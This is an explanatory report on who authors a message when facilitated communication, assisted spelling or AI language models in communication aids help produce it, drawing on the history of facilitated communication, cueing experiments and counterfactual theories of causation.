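# Whose message is it? Verifying authorship when AI completes or drafts what people say

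## Facilitated communication, communication aids and AI that writes for its users

Someone who cannot speak may point to letters on a board that another person holds, or choose words on a screen for a computer to say aloud. Other people, with and without disabilities, let an AI system finish their sentences or write the first draft. All such help raises the question of whether the content of the message depends on what the person meant to say or whether the helper supplied it. This question of authorship has a long and partly unhappy history in work with people who have communication disabilities, and AI writing tools now raise it in a new form.

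### Communication aids and their speed

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is any method or device that supplements or replaces speech. In its guide *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the US professional body for speech therapists and audiologists, also includes help with writing and understanding language. AAC tools include manual signs, paper word lists, picture books and computers with a synthetic voice (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, 2025). Some users have had an impairment since birth or early childhood, while others lost their speech as adults through a stroke, motor neurone disease or certain cancers.

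More than 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide cannot rely on speech alone, according to the RERC on AAC's *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2024), a white paper from a US research centre for the field. ASHA's *Back-to-School* (2026), a set of tips for schools, puts the number of people who use a communication device in the United States lower, at more than 2 million.

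How people enter words into a communication device depends on which movements they can control. Someone with good hand control types on a phone or tablet. Someone without it may steer a cursor with their head or eyes. A person with only one reliable movement can use scanning, in which the device highlights groups of letters in turn and the user presses a switch when it reaches the right one. Many users pick from stored words or pictures instead of spelling. As Griffiths and colleagues note, the device's designers or the people who support the user usually choose these words and pictures. Other people therefore influenced users' wording long before AI did.

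Communicating with these aids is slow. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 to 18 words a minute as the typical rate for AAC users, against 125 to 185 for speech. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate nearer 2 for some people who cannot use an ordinary keyboard. Speed varies a lot with the method. Koester and Arthanat's review, *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, pooled 39 studies, whose participants were not all AAC users, and found averages of 12.5 words a minute on a physical keyboard, 4.2 on an on-screen keyboard with a cursor and 1.7 with scanning. Individual rates on the physical keyboard ranged from about 1 word a minute to 48.

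A ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to say, but forty seconds to type at 15 words a minute and five minutes at 2 words a minute, by which time the conversation has probably moved on. Users often make up for the delay by keeping their turns to a word or two. Prediction can therefore help them a great deal by saving keystrokes.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper called a facilitator physically supports a disabled person who points to letters, pictures or objects, usually by holding or touching the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder (ASHA's 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*). *Keyboard Helps Autistic Youths Find Their Voices, Advocates Say* (Viadero, 1992) describes a typical pair. Bernard, an autistic 17-year-old at a residential school in the United States, had until then communicated with three hand signs. His speech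 therapist put her index finger under his wrist while he struck the keys of a small electronic keyboard, and misspelled but complete sentences came out. Facilitators often tried to "fade" their touch by moving from the hand to the elbow and then the shoulder. But Bernard still needed a particular partner. His classroom teacher tried for eight months with little success and gave up.

Facilitated communication was based on the theory that many people who do not speak have intact language but lack control over their movements. A facilitator would steady the person's hand, pull it back between letters and give the person confidence. If the theory was right, psychologists had badly underestimated many people.

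Rosemary Crossley, a teacher at an institution in Melbourne, began using the method in the 1970s with children who had cerebral palsy, according to Skeptic's *Facilitated Communication*, a critical history by an autism researcher. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University in New York State, saw her work in 1989. The next year he published an enthusiastic account in the *Harvard Educational Review*, and he founded an institute at Syracuse to teach it. The method required little more than a letter board and a willing helper, and the institute's workshops lasted from a few hours to three days. By June 1992, Viadero reported, Biklen and his staff had trained more than 1,500 facilitators in two years. By 1993, when the US television documentary *Prisoners of Silence* aired on Frontline, thousands of people had taken up the method.

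Because of messages typed through facilitated communication (FC), schools moved children into regular classes, and families and carers made decisions about medical treatment and where a disabled adult should live. Some messages accused parents of sexual abuse. Education Week (1993), using the Syracuse centre's own figures, counted at least 22 such cases made public since 1990. Blinded tests, in which the facilitator did not know the right answer, then found that facilitators were writing the messages, mostly without realising it. ASHA now calls FC "a discredited technique that should not be used".

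### Assisted spelling

In assisted spelling, a later group of methods, the helper holds the letter board without touching the speller's arm or hand to guide it. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the best-known version, the Rapid Prompting Method, for her autistic son Tito, who later wrote and typed on his own. Elizabeth Vosseller, a former speech-language pathologist who trained with Mukhopadhyay, founded another, Spelling to Communicate.

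The helper still does a good deal. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method*, its second position statement of 2018, notes that the instructor typically holds the board, often moves it, and gives repeated prompts by voice, sound, sight or touch. The Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, describes a session in Texas in which Mukhopadhyay held up a clear plastic sheet printed with the alphabet and asked a 22-year-old woman to make up a story. When the woman got stuck, Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped the area under the board or leaned towards a letter, and the woman went on spelling.

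Spelling to Communicate alone has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries, who insist that a method without touch has nothing to do with FC. The National Autism Center (2026), a US organisation, disagrees, describing these methods as old facilitated approaches under new names. Eliminating touch removes one way a helper could steer a message, but a helper who can see the letters and move the board could still steer it in other ways. Researchers have tested FC many times and it failed, whereas a review still awaiting publication in July 2026 found no published study that had tested who authors the messages in assisted spelling.

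### From finished words to unprompted replies

An AI system can now take the helper's place. The systems discussed here rely on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Given "I would like a cup of", a language model assigns "tea" and "coffee" much higher probabilities than "gravel". It writes a sentence by selecting a probable piece, adding it to the text and calculating again. The probabilities come from training on an enormous quantity of writing. Griffiths and colleagues point out that nearly all of this writing is by people other than the user and without the user's disability. Anything personal has to come from the user's input or from the context, which is whatever else the system receives, such as the conversation so far, a profile or past messages.

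In an invented example, Ruth types with her eyes at about 2 words a minute. Her brother asks, "Are you coming to Mum's on Sunday?" She wants to answer, "Not this Sunday, I'm too tired." Spelling that out without help would take about thirty selections and three minutes.

Completing a word is the most modest kind of help. Once Ruth has typed "Not this Su", almost no word other than "Sunday" fits. The screen shows it, and she selects it.

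A device can also suggest the next word before she has typed any of it. After "I'm too", it shows "busy", "late" and "tired", and again she finds the word she wants, "tired". If "tired" had not been on the list, she would have had to type its five letters or accept a word that was nearly right.

With keyword expansion, Ruth enters "not Sunday tired" and the system writes "I can't come on Sunday because I'm tired." Weinberg and colleagues describe KwickChat, a research system that works in a similar way. The model has to infer how the words fit together, and it can get this wrong. The same keywords could produce "I won't be tired by Sunday", and her brother would then expect her to come.

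The next step is to suggest a whole reply. When a microphone picks up her brother's question, Ruth's screen offers "Yes, see you there!", "What time?" and "Sorry, I can't make it." She chooses the last, which is true and takes only one selection, but leaves out the reason. *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 12 people who use AAC tried live suggestions from a language model for lengthening short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for assistance. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted the phrases to match their own way of communicating.

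A system that has a profile of Ruth can make the draft sound more like her. Suppose a care worker has entered that she loves gardening and her mother's roast dinners. The draft now reads, "Wouldn't miss Mum's roast! Shall I bring some flowers?" Anyone who knows Ruth would recognise her in it, but it is the opposite of what she meant. Griffiths and colleagues simulated such drafting with ChatGPT. They gave it a few facts about an imaginary user (her home town, her football club, her taste for Marvel comics), and each time they typed "next" it produced another chatty line in her name. They worry that somebody else may have written the profile, and may have been wrong about the user.

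The personal material can come from the user instead. *I, Robot?* describes how its lead author, who has used AAC full-time for more than a decade, collected seven months of his own messages, trained a model on them with his colleagues and then used its suggestions daily for three months. The model picked up his mixture of Spanish and English and his Argentine slang, but it also suggested intimate details in front of the wrong people. Training on a user's own words clearly makes the suggestions sound more like that user, but those words record what the user meant on earlier occasions, and they may want to say something different today.

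In the most extreme case, Ruth does nothing, and the device says "Yes, see you there!" in a synthetic voice when her brother finishes his question. Griffiths and colleagues also simulated this, by giving ChatGPT only the conversation partner's side of a chat about the rain and a night out on Friday. ChatGPT produced pleasant replies without any input from a user. This was a demonstration and not a product, although researchers have for years imagined communication aids that generate replies from a partner's speech. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the language model in such a system occupies the position that the facilitator had in FC. They do not say the same of every aid that uses a language model, and Ruth's example supports the distinction, since it would be odd to deny that she is the author when the device has only finished the word "Sunday".

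It is harder to say where along this range Ruth stops being the author. Her contribution falls from about thirty selections to one and then to none, while the messages stay just as fluent. ASHA tells school staff who talk with a student using AAC not to guess, finish sentences or answer questions for the student. Predictive systems, however, are designed to guess and finish sentences, and that is why they are valuable to someone at Ruth's speed.

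### Writers without a disability

Phones and email programs offer completions and ready-made replies to everyone, and anyone with a chatbot can ask for a complete letter of apology, skim it and send it. The recipient is in much the same position as Ruth's brother, because the sender may have meant every word or only that some apology was due. Senders can also be unsure whether the words are their own. Weinberg and colleagues cite research in which people often did not feel that they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

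Mistakes in AI-drafted messages matter more for disabled users because they can be harder to correct. A man who sends a careless AI draft can phone the next day to correct it. Ruth has to make her correction through the same device, at the same 2 words a minute and perhaps with the same predictions on the screen, so she may find it easier to let a wrong message stand. Some AAC users cannot read the draft, or may not understand what the device has said for them, so they cannot object to it.

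Ruth's brother has heard "Yes, see you there!" A language model would produce this reply because it is polite and ordinary. In a week when she felt better, Ruth might also have spelled it out letter by letter. The words would be the same in both cases, so he needs other evidence to tell whether the message says what she meant.

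## What makes a message the user's own

### Animator, author and principal

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker, usually pictured as one person, into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author has "selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words for them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who has to answer for them. Different people can fill these roles. In an example from Goodwin's *Participation* (2004), a press secretary utters a statement that a speechwriter wrote, and the head of state is responsible for it.

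A communication device with AI can split the roles in a similar way. Suppose Ruth picks the suggested reply "Sorry, I can't make it." A language model composed it, a synthetic voice speaks it, and her brother will hold Ruth to it. The voice is the least troubling part because, as Goffman remarked, people already share the animator's job with telephones and loudspeakers.

AI help also splits roles that Goffman treated as single. His author selects both the sentiments and the words, but when Ruth enters "not Sunday tired" and the model writes the sentence, she selects the sentiment and the model selects the words. His principal is someone whose beliefs the words express and who is committed to what they say. If the device answers "Yes, see you there!" without any input, Ruth's family will expect her at lunch, even though the words don't express any belief of hers. Griffiths and colleagues address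 this kind of split when they ask who creates a message's intent and who generates its content.

Ruth's brother wants to know whether she is coming, and he probably doesn't mind who chose the words. Goffman noted that people do not always speak their own words, even in unrehearsed talk, and someone who quotes a proverb can mean it completely. This report therefore counts a person as the author of a message when its content depends on what that person meant to say. The content is what the recipient would take the person to be telling them. "I can't come on Sunday" and "Sunday's no good for me" have the same content, while "I can't come on Sunday because I'm tired" has more content.

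### The dependence test

Two conditions turn this definition into a test. The user condition is that the message would have been different if the user had meant something else. The helper condition is that the message would have stayed the same if only the helper's expectations had changed. A facilitator's expectations are beliefs about what the disabled person wants to say. A language model's expectations are its probabilities, which come from its training and the context.

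An example from the philosophy of causation shows why it helps to vary what the user wants and what the model predicts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both and advance. Either order would have been enough, so the advance alone doesn't show whose order they are following. But soldiers obey the higher rank. If the major had shouted a different order, they would have followed it, and if only the sergeant's order had been different, they would still have advanced. When Ruth wants to come to lunch and the model also predicts "Yes, see you there!", she is the author if she is in the major's position, meaning that the message would have changed if she had wanted something else, but not if only the model's prediction had been different.

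A device that answers without any input fails both conditions. The reply would have been the same whether Ruth meant yes, no or nothing at all, but a different profile might have changed it.

A message can also meet one condition and fail the other. A button stuck on "Yes" meets the helper condition, because nobody's expectations affect it, but it would play "Yes" whatever Ruth meant. Or suppose she enters "not Sunday tired" and a system with a profile of her writes, "I can't come on Sunday because I'm tired, but save me some roast." If she had meant to accept, she would have entered other words and the message would have been different. But the request for roast would not have been there if her care worker had never put roast dinners in the profile. Ruth is the author of the refusal and the reason, but the system supplied the request, so it is often better to apply the test to each thing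 a message conveys than to the message as a whole.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed similar conditions for knowledge in 1981. As Barrington explains in *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (2020), Nozick held that someone knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would still believe it in slightly different circumstances where it was true. Such a belief tracks the truth, much as an authored message tracks what the user means. Philosophers have spent decades building counterexamples to such conditions, and several of these counterexamples also apply to messages.

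Language models often select at random among probable continuations, so the same input can produce different messages. A test of whether a message depends on what the user means must therefore allow for chance. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, required only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Suppose a device produces an acceptance 95% of the time when Ruth means yes and 5% of the time when she means no. Its acceptances depend heavily on what she means. If the figures were 95% and 90%, they would hardly depend on it.

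### Typing, truth and the feeling of ownership

The author of a message is the person who chooses its content, whoever types it. *Why FC isn't AAC for people with disabilities*, by the linguist Katharine Beals, a critic of facilitated communication (FC), describes how scanning also works with a human partner, who offers letters or pictures one at a time while the user blinks, grunts or nods at the right one. The user is the author even if the partner writes down every letter. In FC, the facilitator was the author even though the disabled person's finger struck the keys.

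A message can also be true by luck. If the device answers for Ruth in a week when she did mean to go, the reply is correct but still not hers. Ruth might also be wide awake but spell out that she is too tired, because she can't face her uncle and wants an excuse. The excuse is false, but it is what she meant to say.

Researchers who study AI writing tools often measure the writer's feeling of ownership rather than authorship. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), for example, is about how adapting an AI system's style to the writer affects "psychological ownership". That feeling matters to writers, but FC facilitators were sincerely mistaken about who wrote the messages, which shows that the feeling is poor evidence of authorship.

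Recipients can also be wrong about whose message it is. *Who said it?*, a poster by DePaul, Cabrera and colleagues, defines authorship by whom communication partners credit with a message's meaning and intent. By that definition, disabled people authored the messages produced through facilitated communication for as long as their families believed they did. But the poster also warns that people may mistake a facilitator's influence for the user's original intent, which is possible only if authorship depends on more than what partners believe.

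### Influence and replacement

Defenders of FC sometimes reply that all communication involves influence, and that people in conversation build meaning together. Beals agrees that what one person says influences what another says, but she distinguishes influencing someone's thoughts from replacing them. In her example of influence, a man is asked how he is doing and says he's OK. His friend says that doesn't sound so good and asks what is going on, and the man admits it has been a long day.

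Beals's example of replacement comes from a test in the documentary *Prisoners of Silence*. The tester showed a disabled person a picture of a cup, then showed the facilitator a picture of a hat. The facilitator thought they had both seen the hat, and the typed answer was "a hat". Beals argues that this could be mere influence, rather than replacement, only if telepathy were involved, and she notes that some proponents of FC have appealed to telepathy.

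The dependence test separates the two cases because the helper condition changes only the helper's expectations, not the user's meaning. The friend's question changed what the man meant to say, so he said more than he had first intended. If he had spent the day on the beach, he would probably have answered the same question differently. In the other case, the word "hat" was typed without the disabled person ever having it in mind.

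Predictive text can influence what a user means to say or replace it. Suppose Ruth, who selects words with her eyes, wants to say she is tired, and the screen offers "busy", "late" and "tired". Seeing "busy" may remind her that she has another engagement, and she may decide to mention that instead. In that case, the prediction has influenced her message. If the list changes order just as her eyes settle on "tired" and the device enters "busy", it has replaced what she meant. Pease and Griffiths, in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, recall an early worry that word prediction was "putting words in people's mouths", a phrase that describes both cases.

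Influence can still be harmful. A device that suggested cheerful replies every day for a year might make Ruth more agreeable. She would still be the author of her messages, so her complaint would be about the pressure on her.

### Hard cases

An interpreter chooses every word, but the speaker can still be the author of the content. If the speaker had said something else, the interpreter would have translated that instead, whatever she had expected to hear. But if she guesses how a sentence will end before the speaker finishes it, that ending fails the helper condition, even if the guess is right. Goffman points out that the speaker may also be reading a text that someone else wrote.

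Whether a speechwriter's text is the speaker's own message depends on how it was written. One president explains her policy to the writer, reads the drafts and strikes out whatever she disagrees with. In Goffman's terms the writer is the author, but the content depends on what the president means to say, so she is its author by the dependence test. Another president reads the speech for the first time from a screen, and a different writer could have given him a different policy. Both presidents are principals, because the public will hold them to their words, and the two speeches may sound exactly alike.

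A lucky guess fails the user condition. If Ruth's brother tells their mother, "She can't come, she's tired," and happens to be right, he would have said it even if Ruth had meant to come. Guesses that are nearly always right are harder cases. Imagine a device that monitors Ruth's sleep and declines invitations after bad nights, which is almost always what she would have done. The dependence test should keep the bad night and change only her decision. If Ruth is exhausted but wants to go anyway, the device still declines, so she is not the author of its refusals, even when they are correct. One could object that if she had meant to accept, she would have slept well, and the device would have accepted. But this argument changes Ruth's decision by changing its cause. Lewis excluded such "backtracking" from his theory, and the dependence test should exclude it too.

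Sometimes a user adopts a suggestion because it is better than what they had in mind. Ruth is spelling out a refusal when the device shows "Could you all come here instead?" She hadn't thought of that, but she likes the idea and selects it. If the model's probabilities had been different, it would not have shown the suggestion and she would have sent the refusal, so the message seems to fail the helper condition. Pease and Griffiths say the debate about authorship in AAC is partly about the source of a message's "originating thought", and here the source is the model. But if a friend at the table had made the same suggestion, nobody would deny that the invitation was Ruth's.

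The test can accommodate this case if it depends on what the user means when she sends the message, whatever she meant when she began. By then Ruth wants her family to come to her, and if the suggestion had vanished, she could have spelled it out slowly. The message counts as hers only if she understood the suggestion and would have passed over one she disliked. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a user who understands and chooses a generated message from one who does not know what the device is producing. The message also has to be what she wants to say. If she settles for "busy" because "tired" is not on the list, she has sent something she did not mean, and a different list would have changed the message.

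The user condition compares a message with what the user meant, but a child who has not yet formed a thought may not have meant anything definite. Griffiths and colleagues write that children who are learning language through a device may have no clear thought to express, particularly about their opinions rather than their basic wants. Such children need extra time to produce a message and extra experience to find out what they think. In an example Griffiths and colleagues adapt from earlier research, a therapist helps a child tell the story behind a photograph. When she asks how the child felt that day, the child selects "nervous". When she asks who the story is about and who else is in the picture, the child selects "me" and "Mom".

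The child had no complete story in mind beforehand, so it makes no sense to ask whether the finished story matches one. The test can still apply to each answer, because the child could have selected "happy" and the story would then have been different. If a language model expands the three answers into "I was nervous, but Mom held my hand and I felt brave," the nervousness and Mom's presence came from the child, but the model added the hand-holding and the bravery. The child might gladly accept these details and might even come to remember the day that way. Griffiths and colleagues worry that children who receive such adult-like sentences will miss the chance to work out what they really think.

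### A system that would have overridden the user

All these cases are consistent with the two conditions, once it is clear what to compare with what. A thought experiment in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) is harder to reconcile with them. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and he will intervene, perhaps with a threat or a potion, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argued that he is just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt added that a machine could take Black's place.

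Suppose that, to keep family conversations pleasant, the managers of Ruth's care home have set her device to replace any refusal she spells out with "Yes, see you there!" just before speaking. This Sunday she feels well and wants to go, so she spells out "Yes, see you there!" and the device speaks it. Her brother would have heard the same words if she had meant to refuse, so the message fails the user condition. Yet it is plainly hers, because she spelled every word and the device changed nothing.

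Nozick considered a similar problem, in which a grandmother sees her grandson running about and knows from this that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, and she would still have believed he was well. Nozick's solution was to compare only cases in which she uses the same method, which is looking at him. If the boy were ill and she looked at him, she would notice. In Ruth's case, this means comparing only messages that she spells and the device speaks as spelled.

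Barrington objects that Nozick gives no principled way to say what the method is. If it is "looking at the boy", an ill grandson might be sitting with a book, and his grandmother would think him well. If it is "watching him run about", he has to be running even when he is ill, and she could never tell that he was ill. Ruth's case has the same difficulty. "Using her device" includes the override, so the message still fails, while "entering exactly these letters" allows no other message.

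One of Lewis's attempts at a similar puzzle is more useful here. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Lewis compared this with a case in which Suzy throws the same way but Billy is absent. There the breaking does depend on her throw, and because the process is the same in both cases, Lewis counted her throw as the cause in both. Frankfurt similarly argued that circumstances which played no part in an action can be subtracted without changing why it happened. The repaired test therefore removes whatever did nothing to produce the message, leaves the rest of the process as it was, and then applies the two conditions. Without the override, a refusal from Ruth would have been sent as a refusal, so she is the author of her acceptance. If the override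 had replaced her words, it would have been part of the process and could not be removed.

The repair requires knowing which parts of the process did not act. The device's log could show whether the override had acted, but there is no log of what a facilitator's hand contributed. Testing the device over many messages would not show whether Ruth was the author of this Sunday's message. If an examiner asked her to refuse ten invitations, the device would produce ten acceptances. The examiner would rightly stop trusting it, even though Ruth was the author of the message this Sunday.

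## How a helper can supply a message without knowing it

### From an expectation to a letter

Facilitators can write whole messages without realising it, even though typing a sentence takes dozens of separate movements. This is partly because of the ideomotor effect, which the physiologist William Carpenter named in 1852. When people think of or expect a movement, their muscles may begin to make it unintentionally, often without their noticing. McGill University gives the example of the Ouija board, where people rest their fingertips on a small pointer and push it from letter to letter while believing that a spirit is spelling out the words.

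A second person, or an animal, can also learn to respond to such movements. In 1904 a trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) recount in *Clever Hands* that von Osten leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped the right number of times, so Hans only had to keep tapping until von Osten straightened. Von Osten angrily denied giving any signal, even after investigators had explained it to him. Psychologists call such signals cues, whether or not the person giving them knows it.

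In facilitated communication (FC), a helper's unconscious cues and the typist's responses to them can together produce a message. Suppose a facilitator has heard that a boy went swimming and expects him to type "swim". He has typed "s", and his finger is moving over the keyboard with her hand under his wrist. When the finger moves away from "w", her hand tenses a little and slows it. When it is above "w", her hand relaxes and the finger drops. She pulls his hand back, as she was trained to, and waits for an "i". With practice and some praise, he learns to press wherever the resistance eases. He may start every movement himself, but which letters he types depends on what she expects.

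The facilitator is also too busy to notice much of this. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an essay on a website critical of FC, cites Genae Hall's 1993 list of facilitators' tasks. Facilitators have to isolate the index finger, position the arm, press backwards after each letter, keep up a rhythm and pull away from obvious errors. A facilitator can recognize a letter as an obvious error only if they already have a word in mind.

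### Measuring the force

Emiko Kezuka measured these pushes and pulls in *The Role of Touch in Facilitated Communication* (1997), which the same website describes in *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*. The main participant, J, had typed with her mother's support for more than six years and had apparently produced poems, essays, arithmetic and sentences in a foreign language. She could press the keys without help but had never produced a message alone.

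J and her mother played a guessing game in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. In some rounds, the mother touched J. In others, Kezuka attached a plastic rod or a ribbon to J's little finger and gave the mother the other end, to measure the force passing between them. Kezuka also recorded both women's arm muscle activity and filmed the sessions.

The answers were correct when the mother could see the card. The force she applied through the rod kept J's finger from leaving the right key and drew it back if it went too far. Slow-motion film showed J making several quick movements above the keys before pressing one, apparently waiting for the force to change. Kezuka concluded that the mother was passing her daughter "not words, but physical force".

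This was one pair, and the mother had invented the technique herself, although it closely resembled FC. But Kezuka then found the same effect in people without disabilities, some of whom said their hand felt heavy as it moved past the right answer. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to J or her mother. According to Kezuka, even a pencil pressed against the person's back is enough contact.

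### Experiments with student facilitators

If the ideomotor effect is common, people with no stake in FC should also produce messages and credit them to someone else. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998) taught 40 college students the method with a commercial training video. Each student then facilitated a woman who they were told was developmentally disabled and could not speak, but who was working with the researchers. All 40 produced responses that they attributed at least partly to her, and most credited her entirely. Yet 89% produced responses that matched information the researchers had given the students, most of which the woman did not know.

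The students also took a common test of ideomotor movement, in which a person holds a pendulum, a weight on a string, that may start to swing as they think about it swinging. Those who responded more strongly to the pendulum tended to respond more in the facilitation task. Telling students about the controversy over FC made no difference.

Wegner and colleagues doubted that the ideomotor effect could explain everything, since ideomotor movements tend to be small and facilitated messages can be long. They proposed that facilitators choose letters through the same mental processes as any deliberate action, and then judge separately who is acting. On this view, people don't know directly that an action is theirs but infer it from clues, and the presence of another person who could be acting can mislead them.

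In the first experiment, 64 students heard yes/no questions and were asked to answer at random. Random answers would have been right about half the time. The students got 54% of the hard questions right but 82% of the easy ones, such as whether a triangle has three sides. In the second experiment, a chance to win $50 for the most random answers did not reduce the number of correct ones, but it made the students underestimate how many they had got right.

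The remaining experiments added a partner. A student rested two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner, who secretly worked with the researchers, laid two fingers on top. The student's task was to sense which key the partner wanted to press. Both wore headphones, but only the student's played the questions. In the third experiment, the 19 students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. On average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers, and none of them gave the correct figure of zero.

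The fourth experiment tested the effect of believing in the method. Some students watched a version of the documentary *Prisoners of Silence* edited to make the method look sound, and others watched a version that debunked it. The believers credited the partner with 41% of the influence and the sceptics with 24%, but the two groups were equally accurate. Believers were also more likely to report a pulse in the partner's finger just before they answered. Knowing about the problem may therefore change how facilitators explain the answers but not which answers they produce.

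The students' correct answers are less surprising than the credit they gave to a partner who had heard nothing. A student asked to answer for someone else may reasonably assume that the other person knows how many sides a triangle has, and in the third experiment students who assumed this did get more easy questions right. Even when students credited the partner, most thought they had contributed more than the partner had. The students tested by Burgess and colleagues were much more thoroughly mistaken, possibly because they watched words appear. Wegner and colleagues expected that seeing such results would strengthen a facilitator's belief.

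Answering yes or no is also much simpler than composing an essay. Wegner and colleagues reply that facilitators build long messages from many small decisions. Some facilitators say they type the first letter of a word to get the person started, or finish a phrase once they understand the gist.

### A board that someone else holds

In assisted spelling, the helper doesn't guide the person's hand. Wegner and colleagues also removed touch in their fifth experiment, in which students tried to answer by empathy alone while their partner sat facing away. The students got 94% of the easy questions right, compared with 92% with touch. They still credited the partner with 32% of the influence, compared with 43% with touch. So helpers don't need contact to supply an answer or to believe it came from someone else.

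But in this experiment the students pressed the keys. When a speller does the pointing, the helper can shape the message only by influencing where the finger goes. A helper who is thinking of "A" may tilt or shift the board so that "A" is easier to reach, hold it still when the finger arrives, and take it away after a letter that looks wrong. Visible and audible cues could also guide the speller. Kezuka noticed that people who knew the answer moved their fingers or heads slightly and stopped their eyes near it. *Whose Voice Is It?* (Elleseff, 2026), a guide for families by a speech-language pathologist, adds facial expression, pacing and verbal cues.

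In an article reprinted by the Oman Observer, Soma Mukhopadhyay, who developed the Rapid Prompting Method, acknowledges that "there are so many chances with the letter board where people can influence it." She says she often sees parents do this out of enthusiasm, but she considers it misuse rather than a fault in the method.

Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, argue that such cueing would be too slow. For each letter, the helper would have to signal one of 26 letters, and the speller would have to detect the signal, interpret it and act on it. The nine experienced spellers they studied pointed to about one letter a second. However, a cue that means "stop here" does not have to identify a letter, and J, after six years of practice, responded to familiar cues almost instantly. J's cues came through touch, though, so her case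 does not show that anyone can follow the movements of a board at that speed. The laboratory studies show that cueing without touch is possible, but not that it produced any particular speller's words.

### The argument from facilitated communication to AI

Griffiths and colleagues apply casuistry to compare FC with some uses of language models. Casuistry is a method in ethics that judges a new case by its likeness to one that people have already judged. The likeness is relevant only if the new case shares whatever decided the earlier one.

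Many professional bodies now advise against facilitated communication (FC) or prohibit it. Griffiths and colleagues, who use FC as their older case, say the problem is the source of the messages. They quote Howard Shane, who ran some of the tests of FC and wrote in 1994 that if the source is questionable, "there is no assurance that communications are authentic".

Griffiths and colleagues then extend the argument to AI. In some communication aids, a language model could write from material supplied by another person or by the device itself, and the listener would still take the message for the user's own. Because the same misattribution discredited FC, they conclude that such aids carry the same ethical risk, which they describe as communication without content or, worse, "communication with someone else's content".

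Their two simulations with ChatGPT illustrate these outcomes. In the first, ChatGPT receives only what a conversation partner says. The partner mentions that it is raining, and ChatGPT replies that rain can be cosy or gloomy and asks which it is today. The partner hates the rain and brings up a night out on Friday. ChatGPT replies that this sounds exciting and asks what the plan is. The partner says it is a pub crawl with a quiz, and ChatGPT asks whether the partner has picked the pubs yet.

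Griffiths and colleagues concede that this might pass for a good chat. It works because almost every reply turns the conversation back to the partner, so the absent user never needs an opinion about rain or pubs. The enthusiasm about Friday is more serious, since a friend could take it as a sign that the user wants to come.

In the second simulation, ChatGPT worked from a profile of a woman who lives in Mansfield, an English town, and likes Manchester City football club. ChatGPT went beyond these details, adding the opinion that Mansfield is "a pretty cool place to live" and a verdict on the team's recent form. The profile might be wrong about her, but even an accurate one would not make these views hers.

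The simulations show that a language model can keep up a conversation for someone who contributes nothing. They could not show how often this happens with real communication aids, because nobody who uses one took part. They also included no user input, so the model was known in advance to be the author, whereas most actual systems start from something the user has entered.

### Where the analogy holds

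The comparison is most useful when the user gives a signal, but a weak one. Suppose Ruth, who selects words with her eyes, is answering her brother's invitation to Sunday lunch. Her gaze wavers between "yes" and "no" in a way that is twice as likely if she means "no" as if she means "yes". But the language model, based on the conversation, gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "yes". A system that combines the two by the usual rule of probability multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 2 for "yes", or about 82%. It therefore says "yes", even though her eye movements favoured "no".

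If her gaze had favoured "no" by 50 to 1, the same system would have said "no". Only a strong signal can overcome the expectation, but the synthetic voice is equally clear whether the signal is strong or weak. In FC, too, a finger wandering over the keys gives a weak signal, which the facilitator's expectation turns into a well-formed word. When facilitators finish a word after getting the gist, they are doing by hand roughly what predictive text does.

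The ideomotor effect does not apply to a language model, however, because a model has no muscles for an expectation to move. In both cases, the content can come from a source other than the person it is attributed to. With a language model, the people at risk of a sincere mistake are those around the device. A care worker, for example, may recognise Ruth in a draft because the care worker wrote the profile it was based on.

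### Where the analogy fails

Ruth can spell messages without prediction, at about 2 words a minute, which shows that she has language and can use it. Prediction only makes her faster. J never produced a message without a facilitator, and much of the excitement about FC came from abilities that people had seen only when a facilitator was present.

Ruth can also read a suggestion and refuse it. A disabled person whose facilitator typed the wrong word had no comparable way to object, because they would have had to type the objection through the same facilitator. This difference disappears if the user is a child who cannot yet read the draft, or if the device speaks before anyone can stop it. It shrinks if refusing takes so much effort that Ruth accepts a sentence that is only nearly right.

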